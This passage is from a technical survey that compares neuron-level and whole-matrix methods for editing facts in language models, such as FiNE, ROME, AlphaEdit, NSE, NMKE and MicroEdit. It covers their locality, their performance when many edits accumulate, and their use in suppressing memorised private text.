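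Failed edits cannot explain much of the result for GPT-J. Edits to random neurons failed 14.4% of the time, and a failed edit may leave other answers unchanged. But even if every failed edit had left all the other answers unchanged, the successful edits would still have preserved about 82% of them.

The selector matters more for aliases. With random neurons, accuracy falls by 30 points on GPT-J, 16 on Llama 2 and 11 on Llama 3. Reasoning from the new fact also gets worse in all three models. The chosen neurons are active when the model is about to give the old answer, probably even when the prompt uses another name for the subject. A random neuron may be active for an accidental reason, such as the prompt's exact wording, so an edit to it is less likely to carry over to other names.

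This control compares chosen neurons with random ones, but it doesn't isolate the effect of editing few neurons. FiNE also mostly edits later layers than ROME does, and the two methods fit their changes differently. ROME fits its change to produce a chosen output at the subject's last token, while FiNE trains its changes on the model's final answer and stops once that answer is probable enough.

Pan and colleagues removed the difference in layers by restricting FiNE to neurons in layer 5 of Llama 2, where ROME makes its edits.

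| Llama 2 7B | Edit success | Relation specificity | Aliases of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, layer 5 | 98.7% | 49.1% | 72.2% |
| FiNE, layer 5 only | 99.0% | 80.2% | 73.7% |
| FiNE, layer 15 only | 100% | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| FiNE, layer 25 only | 100% | 95.4% | 85.8% |
| FiNE, any layer except the last three | 99.9% | 92.6% | 89.8% |

When both methods edit the same layer, FiNE still beats ROME by 31 points on relation specificity and scores nearly the same on the other two measures. That gap must come from editing few neurons or from fitting the edit differently. The rest of FiNE's advantage seems to come from editing later layers, which may help ROME too. When Pan and colleagues stopped using causal tracing to choose where ROME edits, its relation specificity on Llama 2 rose from 49.1% to 62.9%, although its fluency fell to 517.

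Depth may also explain part of the selector's effect on aliases. In layer 5, the highest-scoring neurons reach 73.7% on aliases, almost the same as random neurons (73.9%). On Llama 3, the highest-scoring neurons in layer 5 do much worse than random neurons, both on aliases (52.1% vs. 79.0%) and on edit success (85.0% vs. 100%). If the random neurons came from all over the model, some were in later layers, and training could rely on those. A better control would draw the random neurons from the same layers as the chosen ones. Without it, we can't tell how much of FiNE's gain comes from finding particular neurons and how much from finding good layers.

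### How many neurons to edit

The same team varied the number of neurons per answer token from 1 to 20. With more neurons, the edits generally carried over better to aliases and consequences, but locality tended to fall slightly. We would expect this trade-off if each extra neuron responds to more ways of asking about the fact and also to some unrelated text.

The small fall in locality is weak evidence that sparsity helps, because all these edits are sparse. Even at 20 neurons per token, FiNE changes only a tiny fraction of Llama 2's 352,256 neurons. A stronger test would use FiNE's loss and stopping rule to train every neuron in a layer. If relation specificity stayed near 80% in layer 5, FiNE's advantage over ROME there would be explained by how it fits its edits rather than how few neurons it changes.

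Training one added neuron can be enough to teach a model new information. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) added a neuron to each of three models and trained only that neuron's weights. On edits that teach the model long passages of text, this reached close to 100% accuracy, judged by how similar in meaning the model's answers were to the intended ones. The new neuron had no earlier role in storing the passage, so the result fits the finding that an edit can succeed away from where a fact is stored. The experiment measured only how well the model learned the text, so it doesn't show whether a one-neuron edit is precise.

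### Facts about other subjects

FiNE's locality scores almost only measure whether an edit changes other facts about the edited subject. Pan and colleagues report that only 0.9% of the locality prompts in WikiData-counterfact name a different subject, as do 0.1% and 0% in their two other datasets. They chose these datasets partly because older benchmarks had not revealed ROME's main weakness, its poor relation specificity. But the datasets barely test whether an edit changes facts about other subjects, which may be FiNE's main weakness.

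FiNE selects neurons that promote the old answer. The neuron that promotes "Delhi" and "Mumbai" for Pooja Hegde is probably also active when GPT-J is about to name the citizenship of other Indian people. If FiNE makes that neuron promote "Terengganu", GPT-J may give Terengganu as the citizenship of some of those people too. ROME's edit is triggered mainly by the subject's name, so it should affect answers about other people less.

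There may be signs of this problem in the scores on questions about other valid answers. These questions have the same subject and relation as the edit, and FiNE preserves only 54% to 65% of the answers. It still scores well above ROME, but on GPT-J and Llama 2, editing random neurons scores 8 to 10 points higher than editing the chosen ones. Neurons that promote one of a person's occupations may also help the model name the others, in which case choosing them makes the edit less local.

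### Fine-tuning chosen neurons

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons*, did test facts about other subjects. Their method, TNF-DA (Targeted Neurons Fine-tuning with Data Augmentation), fine-tunes the 1% of neurons that matter most for a fact. It finds them by applying causal tracing to single neurons, adding noise to the whole prompt rather than just the subject. Tracing every neuron would be slow, so TNF-DA first narrows the search to neurons whose activations change most under the noise.

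Zhou and colleagues found that facts with the same relation share many of these neurons. In the smallest GPT-2 model, a relation's most common neuron was chosen for an average of 99% of its facts. Editing the developer of one product might therefore change the model's answers about many other products. To prevent this, TNF-DA also trains on prompts that combine the same relation with other subjects and penalises changes to the model's predictions on them.

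They tested the method on 2,000 CounterFact edits to facts that GPT-2 XL already knew.

| Method | New answer | Paraphrases | Facts about other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.8% | 70.0% | 30.7% |
| TNF-DA | 98.5% | 87.2% | 79.4% |
| TNF-DA with random neurons | 94.5% | 66.0% | 32.1% |
| TNF-DA with extra prompts chosen at random | 98.5% | 88.6% | 56.9% |
| ROME | 99.6% | 95.1% | 80.5% |
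| MEMIT | 90.2% | 76.4% | 96.0% |

Here the choice of neurons has a large effect on locality. Training a random 1% of neurons preserves 32.1% of facts about other subjects, hardly more than ordinary fine-tuning does, so limiting the number of neurons barely improves locality on its own. This looks like the opposite of the result for FiNE.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so TNF-DA edits about 3,000 of them, while FiNE edits about 20. TNF-DA also trains the weights that compute each neuron's activation, so a neuron can become active on text where it was previously inactive. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the model took longer to learn the new answer when the edit used random neurons. If this is typical, random neurons may need larger changes, which would do more damage elsewhere.

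The row with randomly chosen extra prompts supports the concern about FiNE. With those prompts, the model kept only 56.9% of its answers about other subjects, even though the edit targeted the neurons that matter most for the fact. It kept more when the extra prompts used the same relation, but FiNE's loss includes no such prompts. However, FiNE changes far fewer neurons and leaves their input weights alone, so it could do much less damage to other subjects, but anyone editing with it would need to measure that.

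TNF-DA clearly improves on fine-tuning but does not beat ROME on any of the three measures. This is evidence that choosing neurons can make fine-tuning more precise, but not that it makes editing more precise than the best alternatives.

### Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble

In *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024) extend the integrated-gradients scores of Dai and colleagues from activations to weights. They add up the scores for each token of the correct answer, select the highest-scoring weight rows across the layers, and train those rows together. They call these rows neurons, but the rows need not correspond to the hidden units of an MLP layer.

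The method changes about 1% of the model's parameters. In Llama 2 7B, that is about 67 million weights, 50% more than ROME changes. The method's results on Llama-2-7B-chat depend heavily on the dataset.

| Dataset | Edit success, ROME | Edit success, Ensemble | Locality, ROME | Locality, Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiData-counterfact | 83.2% | 99.0% | 65.4% | 65.1% |
| ZsRE (question answering) | 96.6% | 97.8% | 27.1% | 76.9% |
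| WikiData-recent (new facts) | 85.1% | 99.5% | 66.2% | 37.6% |

The method installs more facts than ROME on every dataset, but its locality is much better on one, about equal on another and much worse on the third. The comparison is rough because Li and colleagues took ROME's scores from the published results of EasyEdit, a software library of editing methods, instead of running ROME themselves. They did not test random rows, so we can't tell from their results whether the selection helped.

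Two of their other experiments are more informative. When they edited fewer parameters, locality improved but edit success and portability got worse, which matches the trade-off that Pan and colleagues found. Using only 200 facts to select the rows, about a quarter of the dataset, worked about as well as using all the facts and gave better locality. Facts in the dataset resemble one another, so the selected rows may be useful for a broad type of fact rather than specific to any one fact. Exact selection for each fact may matter less than the names of these methods suggest.

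### Newer models

In *FiNE*, a journal version of their earlier work, Yang, Pan and colleagues also tested the method on two newer Qwen models from Alibaba and compared it with AlphaEdit as well as ROME.

| Model | Relation specificity, ROME | AlphaEdit | FiNE | Aliases, ROME | AlphaEdit | FiNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.3% | 52.6% | 83.3% | 64.9% | 54.3% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.3% | 55.1% | 96.5% | 70.4% | 63.2% | 88.0% |

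FiNE's advantage is about as large as before, and it changes only about 110,000 weights per fact in Qwen3-14B. It also loses little fluency on that model, scoring 598 compared with 608 for ROME and 613 for the unedited model. AlphaEdit protects a set of keys, but this helps only a little with other facts about the edited subject, possibly because few of those keys come from text about that subject.

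These results make it unlikely that FiNE's high relation specificity is limited to older models. However, they are not an independent replication, because Yang and colleagues are largely the same researchers and used the same benchmark. An independent test on recent models still appears to be missing. Such a test would be most useful if it included prompts about other subjects with the same old answer and compared the chosen neurons with random ones from the same layers.

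### Using a run-time intervention and a weight edit together

FiNE uses neuron scores to decide where to edit, but it doesn't combine a weight edit with a change to activations while the model runs. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can do both, letting users queue weight edits and neuron interventions in any order. They can switch a neuron off by setting its activation to zero, or on by setting it to the largest activation in its layer. The tool then shows which tokens the residual stream favours after each layer.

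Benz and colleagues used ROME to change Elon Musk's birthplace in GPT-2 XL from South Africa to Germany. "Germany" became the leading token at layer 24 in the edited model, whereas "South" had not led until layer 42 in the original. The researchers take this earlier shift as a sign that ROME does not simply replace the stored fact. However, this is a single example, and they did not run the same test on a neuron-level edit.

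None of the studies discussed here compares using a run-time neuron intervention and a weight edit together on a single fact with using either alone. Adila and colleagues combined the two, but to adapt models to whole tasks. A fair experiment on single facts would compare the side effects of the combination and of each method alone at equal edit success, since a weaker edit usually does less damage.

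The run-time part would also have to do something that a weight edit cannot, such as zeroing a neuron only at the last token of the prompt. For the Pooja Hegde edit, a researcher could silence the neurons that promote "Delhi" and "Mumbai" at that token while using ROME to install "Terengganu". This would reduce support for the old answer, so a smaller weight edit might be enough. But silencing those neurons would also affect prompts about other Indian citizens, unless a detector limited the intervention to prompts about Hegde.

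## Does choosing neurons help when many edits accumulate?

An editing method that changes one fact cleanly can still ruin a model after a thousand consecutive edits. Neuron-level methods have kept models usable through thousands of edits, but choosing neurons may not be the reason. In the clearest ablation, removing the neuron selection made almost no difference, and some methods that update whole weight matrices keep models usable through at least as many edits.

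### Why small errors add up

In sequential editing, each edit starts from the weights that the previous edit left behind. A ROME edit slightly changes the layer's output on inputs whose keys overlap with the edited one, and over T edits these spillovers add up. On an input with key k', the total change is:

s₁δ₁ + s₂δ₂ + … + s_T δ_T

Here δₜ is the change that edit t makes on its own target, and sₜ is the fraction of it that spills over to k'. Suppose every sₜ is 2% and every δₜ has the same length. If the changes from 2,000 edits point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, and the total change at k' is about 0.02 × √2,000, or 0.9 times the length of one δₜ. If they all point in the same direction, the total is 40 times that length. Even the smaller total could change an answer that no single edit would have affected.

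The input might also be the prompt for an earlier edit, in which case the model gradually loses the earlier edits. Restricting each edit to one neuron doesn't prevent this, because the edit still affects any later input that activates the neuron.

In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) found that locate-then-edit methods overfit to the new facts and make the norm of the edited matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) grow disproportionately. They argue that the methods depend on this growth because it gives the edited layer's output more influence. A transformer rescales the residual stream before passing it to each layer, so a longer output vector from one layer reduces the relative contribution of the others.

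Finally, each edit changes the activations that later layers receive, so statistics collected from the original model describe the edited one less accurately as edits accumulate. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) traces lost abilities to the weight matrix itself. Repeated updates distort its dominant singular directions, the directions in which it acts most strongly.

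Edit success can stay high even as the model's text breaks down. *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* gives an example from GPT-J after 2,000 edits with MEMIT, 98.6% of which had succeeded by the usual measure. One edit changed the location of Lower Assam from India to Romania. When asked about the region's surroundings, the model repeated "Romania" until the reply ended.

### Early evidence of lost abilities

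Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) were among the first to test edited models on ordinary tasks, in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*. They applied four editing methods to GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1 7B and LLaMA-2 7B, and tested the edited models on eight tasks, including arithmetic, summarisation and sentiment analysis. With ROME, performance fluctuated and fell as edits accumulated. MEMIT and MEND, which can install several facts at once, usually did more damage with larger batches.

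Knowledge Neurons, the method that changes only a few neurons, had the worst result. A single edit changed less than 1% of the parameters but reduced performance to nearly zero on all eight tasks, probably because the method adds a large vector of fixed size to each chosen neuron, whatever the model. Changing few neurons therefore doesn't protect a model if the change to each one is too large.

Gu and colleagues attributed the side effects of editing to excessive weight changes and proposed RECT, which computes an update, keeps the changes that are largest relative to the original weights, and sets the rest to zero. RECT reduced the side effects while retaining over 94% of the editing performance. The models they tested are now old, but later methods still address the same problem.

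### MEMIT: a compromise between new and old facts

MEMIT installs a batch of facts together. Let the columns of K₁ be the keys of the new facts and the columns of V₁ the outputs they need. The missing part of those outputs is R = V₁ − WK₁, and the update to one layer is:

ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₀ contains keys from ordinary text, so K₀K₀ᵀ serves the same purpose as C in ROME. In sequential editing, a third term inside the brackets, K_pK_pᵀ, accounts for the keys of earlier edits.

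This update minimises the squared error on the new facts plus the squared change on the old keys. Minimising the total does not guarantee that a new fact is fully installed or that any particular old output stays the same. For a single edit, the update has the same form as ROME's but produces only a fraction s/(1 + s) of the intended change, where s = k*ᵀC⁻¹k*. In the earlier three-neuron example, with C as the identity, s is 5, so the output changes by 0.83δ, and the spillover shrinks by the same factor.

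MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, such as layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3 8B. The lowest layer supplies a fifth of the missing change, the next a quarter of what remains, and so on until the last layer supplies the rest. All five contribute equally if each layer supplies its exact share. This makes the change to each layer smaller, but nothing limits the sum of those changes over thousands of edits.

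### AlphaEdit: a constraint on each update

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced this compromise with a constraint. They compute a projection matrix P that removes from any update the part that would act on preserved keys. To build it, they find the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ whose eigenvalues are close to zero, put them in the columns of a matrix U, and set P = UUᵀ. If the eigenvalues are exactly zero, PK₀ = 0, and the following update leaves the layer's output on every key in K₀ unchanged:

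ΔW = R K₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

The three-neuron example included an update of this kind (5/12 δ, 1/6 δ and −1/12 δ), which left the output for k' unchanged. If k' were the only preserved key, AlphaEdit would give an update with the same proportions, but the identity matrix in its formula would shrink it to 83% of this size.

The guarantee covers only the keys in K₀, which come from a sample of 100,000 Wikipedia facts. It is also approximate, because real eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, and Fang and colleagues treat any value below 0.01 as zero. A layer of Llama 3 8B has 14,336 neurons, so 100,000 varied keys could easily leave no exact null space. Earlier edits get weaker protection because the method only penalises changes to their outputs.

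The null space is also limited in size. With three neurons, each independent key that we protect removes one direction, so after three keys no update is possible. A larger layer has more room, but each new edit adds a key that later edits should protect.

Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit and MEMIT with 2,000 edits in batches of 100. AlphaEdit clearly beat MEMIT, especially on Llama 3 8B, where its edit success on CounterFact was 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. After 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, the model still performed as well as the original on six language tasks, while models edited with other methods had scores approaching zero by 2,000 edits.

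### NSE: choosing the most active neurons

*Neuron-Level Sequential Editing* introduces NSE, a modification of MEMIT. For each fact, NSE selects the most active neurons in a layer until they cover 80% of the layer's total absolute activation, then solves for an update to only those neurons. If the result is still too far from its target, NSE edits the same layers again.

NSE also uses weight rewinding, which means it computes the target output for each new fact with the original model rather than the edited one. Otherwise, errors from earlier edits would affect later targets and could compound. The edits themselves still accumulate in the current weights.

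The NSE experiments do not include AlphaEdit, but the NSE and AlphaEdit papers share some authors and report matching MEMIT results, so we can compare the methods across papers. The table shows CounterFact results after 2,000 edits in batches of 100. An edit passes if the new answer is more probable than the old one, which is the easier criterion.

| Model and method | Edit success | Paraphrases | Facts about other subjects |
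|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, NSE | 96.1% | 78.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.6% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 96.4% | 75.5% |
| GPT-J, NSE | 99.6% | 91.9% | 79.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 94.7% | 85.8% | 60.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 99.5% | 94.0% | 66.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, NSE | 96.8% | 87.7% | 72.1% |

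NSE preserves more facts about other subjects than AlphaEdit on all three models. On Llama 3, it scores 87.7%, close to the unedited model's 89.5%. However, its edits carry over less well to paraphrases, and it does worse on ZsRE, which requires the model to give the new answer. NSE installs 62.3% of the ZsRE facts in Llama 3, compared with 94.5% for AlphaEdit and 34.6% for MEMIT. Another table in the NSE paper gives 92.2% after a single pass, which is inconsistent with the 62.3% figure. Like AlphaEdit, NSE kept Llama 3's scores on six language tasks close to their original level through 3,000 edits.

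The ablations show which parts of NSE matter.

| Version of NSE | Paraphrases, Llama 3 | Other subjects, Llama 3 | Paraphrases, GPT-J | Other subjects, GPT-J | Paraphrases, GPT-2 XL | Other subjects, GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78.4% | 87.7% | 91.9% | 79.0% | 87.7% | 72.1% |
| Without neuron selection | 77.1% | 87.7% | 91.5% | 79.1% | 85.1% | 73.1% |
| Without weight rewinding | 91.2% | 76.6% | 95.0% | 74.0% | 90.1% | 61.7% |

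Neuron selection does not improve NSE's locality, the share of facts about other subjects that it preserves. Removing neuron selection leaves locality the same or slightly higher and lowers the paraphrase score by at most 2.6 points. Weight rewinding improves locality by 5 to 11 points but somewhat lowers the paraphrase score. These results do not support the idea that NSE protects other facts by leaving most neurons unchanged. However, the researchers removed only one part at a time, so neuron selection could still matter more in a method without rewinding.

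Other experiments in the paper support the same conclusion. Scoring neurons by their weights or by their effect on the residual stream, instead of by activation, changed every reported CounterFact percentage by less than one point. On Llama 3, with batches of 200, locality stayed between 87% and 89% as the share of total activation that the selected neurons had to cover varied from 10% to 90%.

Low overlap between the neurons that edits change isn't enough to make a series of edits work. In layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3, consecutive edits had an overlap score of 0.37 and 96.1% of edits succeeded. In layers 27 to 31, the overlap was only 0.11, but success fell to 86.4%. If neuron selection worked by keeping edits apart, the later layers should have done better, although depth probably explains much of the difference.

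*MEMOIR* (2025) also gives each edit a small set of columns in a weight matrix, chosen according to the input's activations, but it uses the opposite selection rule, steering changes away from the most influential features. The aim is for different prompts to use different columns, so that edits overlap less.

### NMKE: general and specific neurons

Liu, Sun and colleagues, in *Edit Less, Achieve More* (2025), report stronger results for neuron selection. Their method, NMKE, computes an AlphaEdit update, then uses a mask to remove the changes to unselected neurons. It scores each neuron by how much increasing its contribution to the residual stream raises the log-probability of the correct answer.

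The mask includes two kinds of neuron. "Knowledge-general" neurons have positive scores on many of the prompts in a batch, while "knowledge-specific" neurons have a very high score on at least one. To decide how many of each to select, NMKE measures how evenly the scores are spread over the layer's d neurons:

H = −(1 / log d) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is neuron i's score, rescaled so that all the scores add up to one. This normalised entropy is 1 if all neurons score equally and 0 if only one neuron has a nonzero score. NMKE selects a fraction aH + b of the neurons, where a and b are constants. In one experiment, this fraction could range only from 30% to 40% for general neurons and from 20% to 30% for specific ones.

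To show that the distinction matters, Liu and colleagues switched off neurons in Llama 2 7B and tested it on college biology questions with four options. Switching off the ten highest-scoring general neurons reduced its accuracy from 37.5% to 4.2%, while switching off ten biology-specific neurons lowered it by only about two percentage points. Losing biology knowledge alone should have left accuracy near 25%, the score expected from random guessing. Accuracy fell further because the model produced brackets and corrupted symbols instead of valid answers. The general neurons may therefore be essential for producing any answer, whether or not they store knowledge.

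The main experiment edited Llama 3 8B Instruct one fact at a time. MEMIT's edit success on ZsRE had fallen to 6% after 100 edits. AlphaEdit lasted longer but also collapsed.

| Edits on ZsRE | Edit success, AlphaEdit | Edit success, NMKE | Locality, AlphaEdit | Locality, NMKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93% | 95% | 58% | 77% |
| 2,000 | 32% | 94% | 6% | 71% |
| 3,000 | 17% | 92% | 2% | 68% |
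| 5,000 | 2% | 86% | 0% | 59% |

After 5,000 edits with NMKE, the model scored 53% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and 40% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. After the same number of edits with AlphaEdit, it scored 27% on MMLU and zero on GSM8K. The model edited with NMKE had scored 64% on GSM8K after 3,000 edits, so the damage from NMKE was accumulating too.

AlphaEdit's collapse at 2,000 edits seems to contradict the results of Fang and colleagues, who used it to install 94.5% of 2,000 ZsRE facts. The main difference is probably batch size. Fang and colleagues made 20 updates of 100 facts each, while Liu and colleagues made 2,000 updates of one fact each. When Liu and colleagues used batches of four, AlphaEdit's success rose to 68%, compared with 90% for NMKE. The number of updates may therefore matter more than the number of facts.

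NMKE's advantage also depends on the model. After 2,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, edit success was 90% with NMKE and 89% with AlphaEdit, while locality was 65% with NMKE and 62% with AlphaEdit. On Qwen2.5-7B, edit success was 96% with NMKE and 92% with AlphaEdit.

The mask seems to help on Llama 3. In one ablation, Liu and colleagues used the same scores to scale each neuron's change instead of setting some changes to zero. After 2,000 edits, scaling gave 72% success and 19% locality, compared with 94% and 74% for the mask.

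But this doesn't show that NMKE picks the right neurons, because Liu and colleagues did not test random ones. The mask also isn't very sparse. It selects about 6,100 to 7,300 neurons in each edited layer, or 42% to 51% of them, whereas FiNE edits about 20 in the whole model. Because NMKE applies the mask after computing an update, the mask also makes the update smaller. After 2,000 edits, NMKE had moved the weights in layer 8 about half as far as AlphaEdit had, so part of its benefit may come from smaller updates. Testing AlphaEdit with a random mask of the same size, and with all its updates scaled down, would separate the effect of choosing neurons from the effect of smaller updates.

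The scoring method made little difference here, as in NSE. After 2,000 edits, three ways of scoring neurons all gave edit success of 93% or 94% and locality between 71% and 77%, though one was much faster than the others.

### MicroEdit: editing learned features

In *MicroEdit*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to avoid shared neurons altogether by editing the learned features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream. They do this because they found up to 18% overlap between the neurons active on two unrelated statements, one about potassium in bananas and the other about the Sun in geocentric models.

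MicroEdit leaves the language model's own weights unchanged. In Llama 3 8B, it connects a trained autoencoder at layer 30 and keeps the 192 most active features for each token. It then trains only those features' output directions until the reconstructed residual stream leads the model to the new answer. At run time, a switch measures the average distance between the original residual stream and its reconstruction. The model uses the edited reconstruction if the distance is below a threshold, and the original stream otherwise.

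After 1,000 ZsRE edits made one at a time, MicroEdit had 87% edit success and 100% locality on Llama 3, and 80% and 98% on Mistral 7B. MEMIT scored no more than 4% on either measure. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3, MicroEdit's locality was still 100%, but its edit success had fallen to 72% and its success on paraphrases to 47%. Wang and colleagues did not compare MicroEdit with AlphaEdit or test the edited models on MMLU or GSM8K.

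| Version of MicroEdit, 1,000 edits | Edit success | Paraphrases | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87% | 65% | 100% |
| Without the limit on active features | 27% | 27% | 100% |
| Without the switch | 85% | 64% | 67% |
| Without training to separate the distances | 50% | 43% | 100% |

Locality is perfect because the model runs with its original weights when the switch is off, so its answers cannot change. MEGA's scope detector protects unrelated answers in much the same way. Without a limit on the number of active features, each edit changes features that other edits rely on, and most of the edits fail. The comparison may exaggerate this effect, because the autoencoder was originally trained with 192 active features and its reconstructions may be poor with any other number.

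In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also edit through learned features, but they use transcoders to trace the features involved in a fact. They report that Gemma 2, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models kept their MMLU and GSM8K performance after 3,000 edits, while other methods gradually ruined the models.

### Have whole-matrix methods caught up?

Whole-matrix methods can also withstand thousands of edits, so selecting neurons isn't necessary for this. In 2025, Gupta and colleagues introduced ENCORE, a whole-matrix method that stops fitting each edit early and limits how much the edited matrix's norm grows. It made 10,000 sequential edits without reducing the model's performance on other tasks, and on Llama 3 8B it was 64% faster than AlphaEdit.

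Work from 2026 also focuses on the size and direction of updates. *Spectral Characterization* proposes REVIVE, which filters out the parts of each update that would disturb the matrix's dominant singular directions. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) found that methods that remain stable over long series of edits share a step called Lifelong Normalization. With this step, successive updates become nearly orthogonal and their norms stay bounded. Removing it made performance collapse immediately. Orthogonal updates limit interference between edits, which neuron selection is also meant to do, but they can still affect every neuron.

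AlphaEdit has clearer limits than its first results suggested. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* confirmed the original edit success and locality at 2,000 edits, again in batches of 100. At 5,000 edits, CounterFact edit success was between 48% and 49% in all four models tested, close to the 50% expected by chance under the easier criterion. At 10,000 edits, GPT-J recovered to 98%, which the study could not explain, while Llama 3 8B reached only 69%. At that point, Llama 3's MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1, and it had become worse at deciding which requests to refuse.

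The study also found that the edited models produced incoherent text, even though their edit scores matched those in the original paper. It could not determine whether AlphaEdit had damaged the models or the published code had a fault. On Gemma 2 2B, AlphaEdit installed only 0.4% of ZsRE facts. That model rescales the MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which may break the assumption in AlphaEdit's formula that a weight change has a linear effect. A method like FiNE, which trains its changes through the whole model, would not need that assumption.

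*LOKI* (2026) points out that MEMIT and AlphaEdit edit the same early layers for every fact, which may be another weakness. Its alternative also uses null spaces but does not store information about past knowledge.

These results are hard to compare with those of NSE and NMKE because the models, datasets and batch sizes differ. Batch size alone may explain why AlphaEdit succeeds in one experiment and collapses in another. A fair comparison would run ENCORE or a method with Lifelong Normalization on the same series of single edits as NMKE, with and without a neuron mask.

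The difficulty of combining edits also depends on more than their number. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested series of edits that all concerned the same subject. On Llama 3.1 8B, the overall score of its own method, RoSE, fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40. Such edits are hard to combine because they share a key at the subject's last token. NSE would not solve this, because it selects neurons by their activations in that key and would choose the same ones each time. Selecting neurons at the end of the prompt might separate the edits, since the activations there also depend on which fact the prompt is about.

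## Can editing chosen neurons stop a model reciting memorised text?

Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word, including private details such as email addresses. Editing a few neurons can stop a model from reciting most of these passages, but the most effective edits also damage its use of the same words in other texts. Memorised text is a direct way to test combining neuron-level interventions with model editing, because researchers can choose the same neurons and either zero them (zero ablation), which removes their entire contribution, or rewrite their output vectors, which only changes that contribution.

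### Zeroing the neurons that recite a passage

In *DEPN*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained BERT on emails from the energy company Enron, then looked for "privacy neurons" that helped it reproduce names and phone numbers. They used integrated gradients, as Dai and colleagues had for facts, but applied the method to every token of a private phrase instead of a single answer token. They then set the activations of the highest-scoring neurons to zero.

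Zeroing 200 neurons in BERT barely raised its perplexity on other Enron emails, from 3.07 to 3.11, while the phone numbers' average exposure fell from 15.74 to 9.78. Exposure measures, on a logarithmic scale, how highly a model ranks the true number among all possible numbers, so the true number typically ended up about 62 times further down the ranking. But the average exposure was only 1.58 in a BERT model that had never seen the emails, so the edited model still retained much of what it had memorised.

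Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested whether methods for selecting neurons can find the ones responsible for one passage. To know which neurons were responsible, they chose 0.1% of a model's neurons at random and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the model had memorised a new sentence. All five methods found these neurons far more often than chance. The best was Hard Concrete, a method adapted from network pruning that learns which neurons to switch off together. When it selected 0.5% of the neurons, its selection included over 80% of the right ones in three of the four models.

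Chang and colleagues' result looks more encouraging than the near-chance precision Boglioni and colleagues measured. But Chang and colleagues stored each sentence in whole output vectors instead of scattered weights, which makes the sentence easier for a neuron selector to find.

Nobody knows which neurons are responsible for a passage that a model memorised in ordinary training, so Chang and colleagues zeroed the selected neurons and measured how many of the passage's tokens the model could still predict when given the correct preceding text. The table shows the results for Pythia-6.9B with 0.5% of the neurons in each layer zeroed (roughly 2,500 in total).

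| Selector | Accuracy lost on the target passage | Accuracy lost on other memorised passages |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Slimming (also from pruning) | 48.7 points | 11.3 points |
| Integrated gradients | 32.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Activation | 26.8 points | 8.1 points |
| Random neurons | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |

The choice of neurons matters, but no selector erased only the intended passage. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing the neurons found for one postal address often damaged recall of other addresses, and there was similar interference among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues point out that the selector may be imprecise, or the model may use the same neurons for related passages. In the second case, even a perfect selector could not zero the neurons for one passage without damaging the others.

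### Rewriting what the neurons write

Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), in *REVS*, lower the rank of one token in a neuron's output vector instead of removing the neuron's whole contribution. They choose neurons that are strongly active on the prompt and whose output vectors favour that token. For each neuron, they convert the output vector into token scores, replace the target token's score with a very low one, and convert the result back. The conversion is inexact, so they repeat these steps until the token's rank is low enough. They do this only for the two rarest tokens in each private string, because anyone trying to extract the string needs all of it.

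In GPT-J, Ashuach and colleagues compared REVS with zeroing on memorised email addresses. Their suppression score reaches 100% if at least one of an address's two edited tokens leaves the model's 100 most probable tokens. Zeroing five neurons scored 73.8%, but the model could no longer reproduce any of the addresses it was supposed to keep. Zeroing one neuron scored 6.8% and kept 31.9% of those addresses. REVS scored 97.2% and kept 69.0% in the main experiments on the same model and data. (The table comparing it with zeroing lists other figures for REVS, but they match its scores on extraction attacks and are probably a copying error.)

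REVS depends heavily on how it selects neurons. On a combined score for suppression and retention, its full selection method got 75.2, compared with 68.8 when neurons were chosen by activation alone and zero when they were chosen at random. Random neurons worked much better with FiNE, probably because FiNE trains its changes until the new answer is likely. REVS only lowers a token's rank in the chosen vectors, which has little effect if those neurons are barely active.

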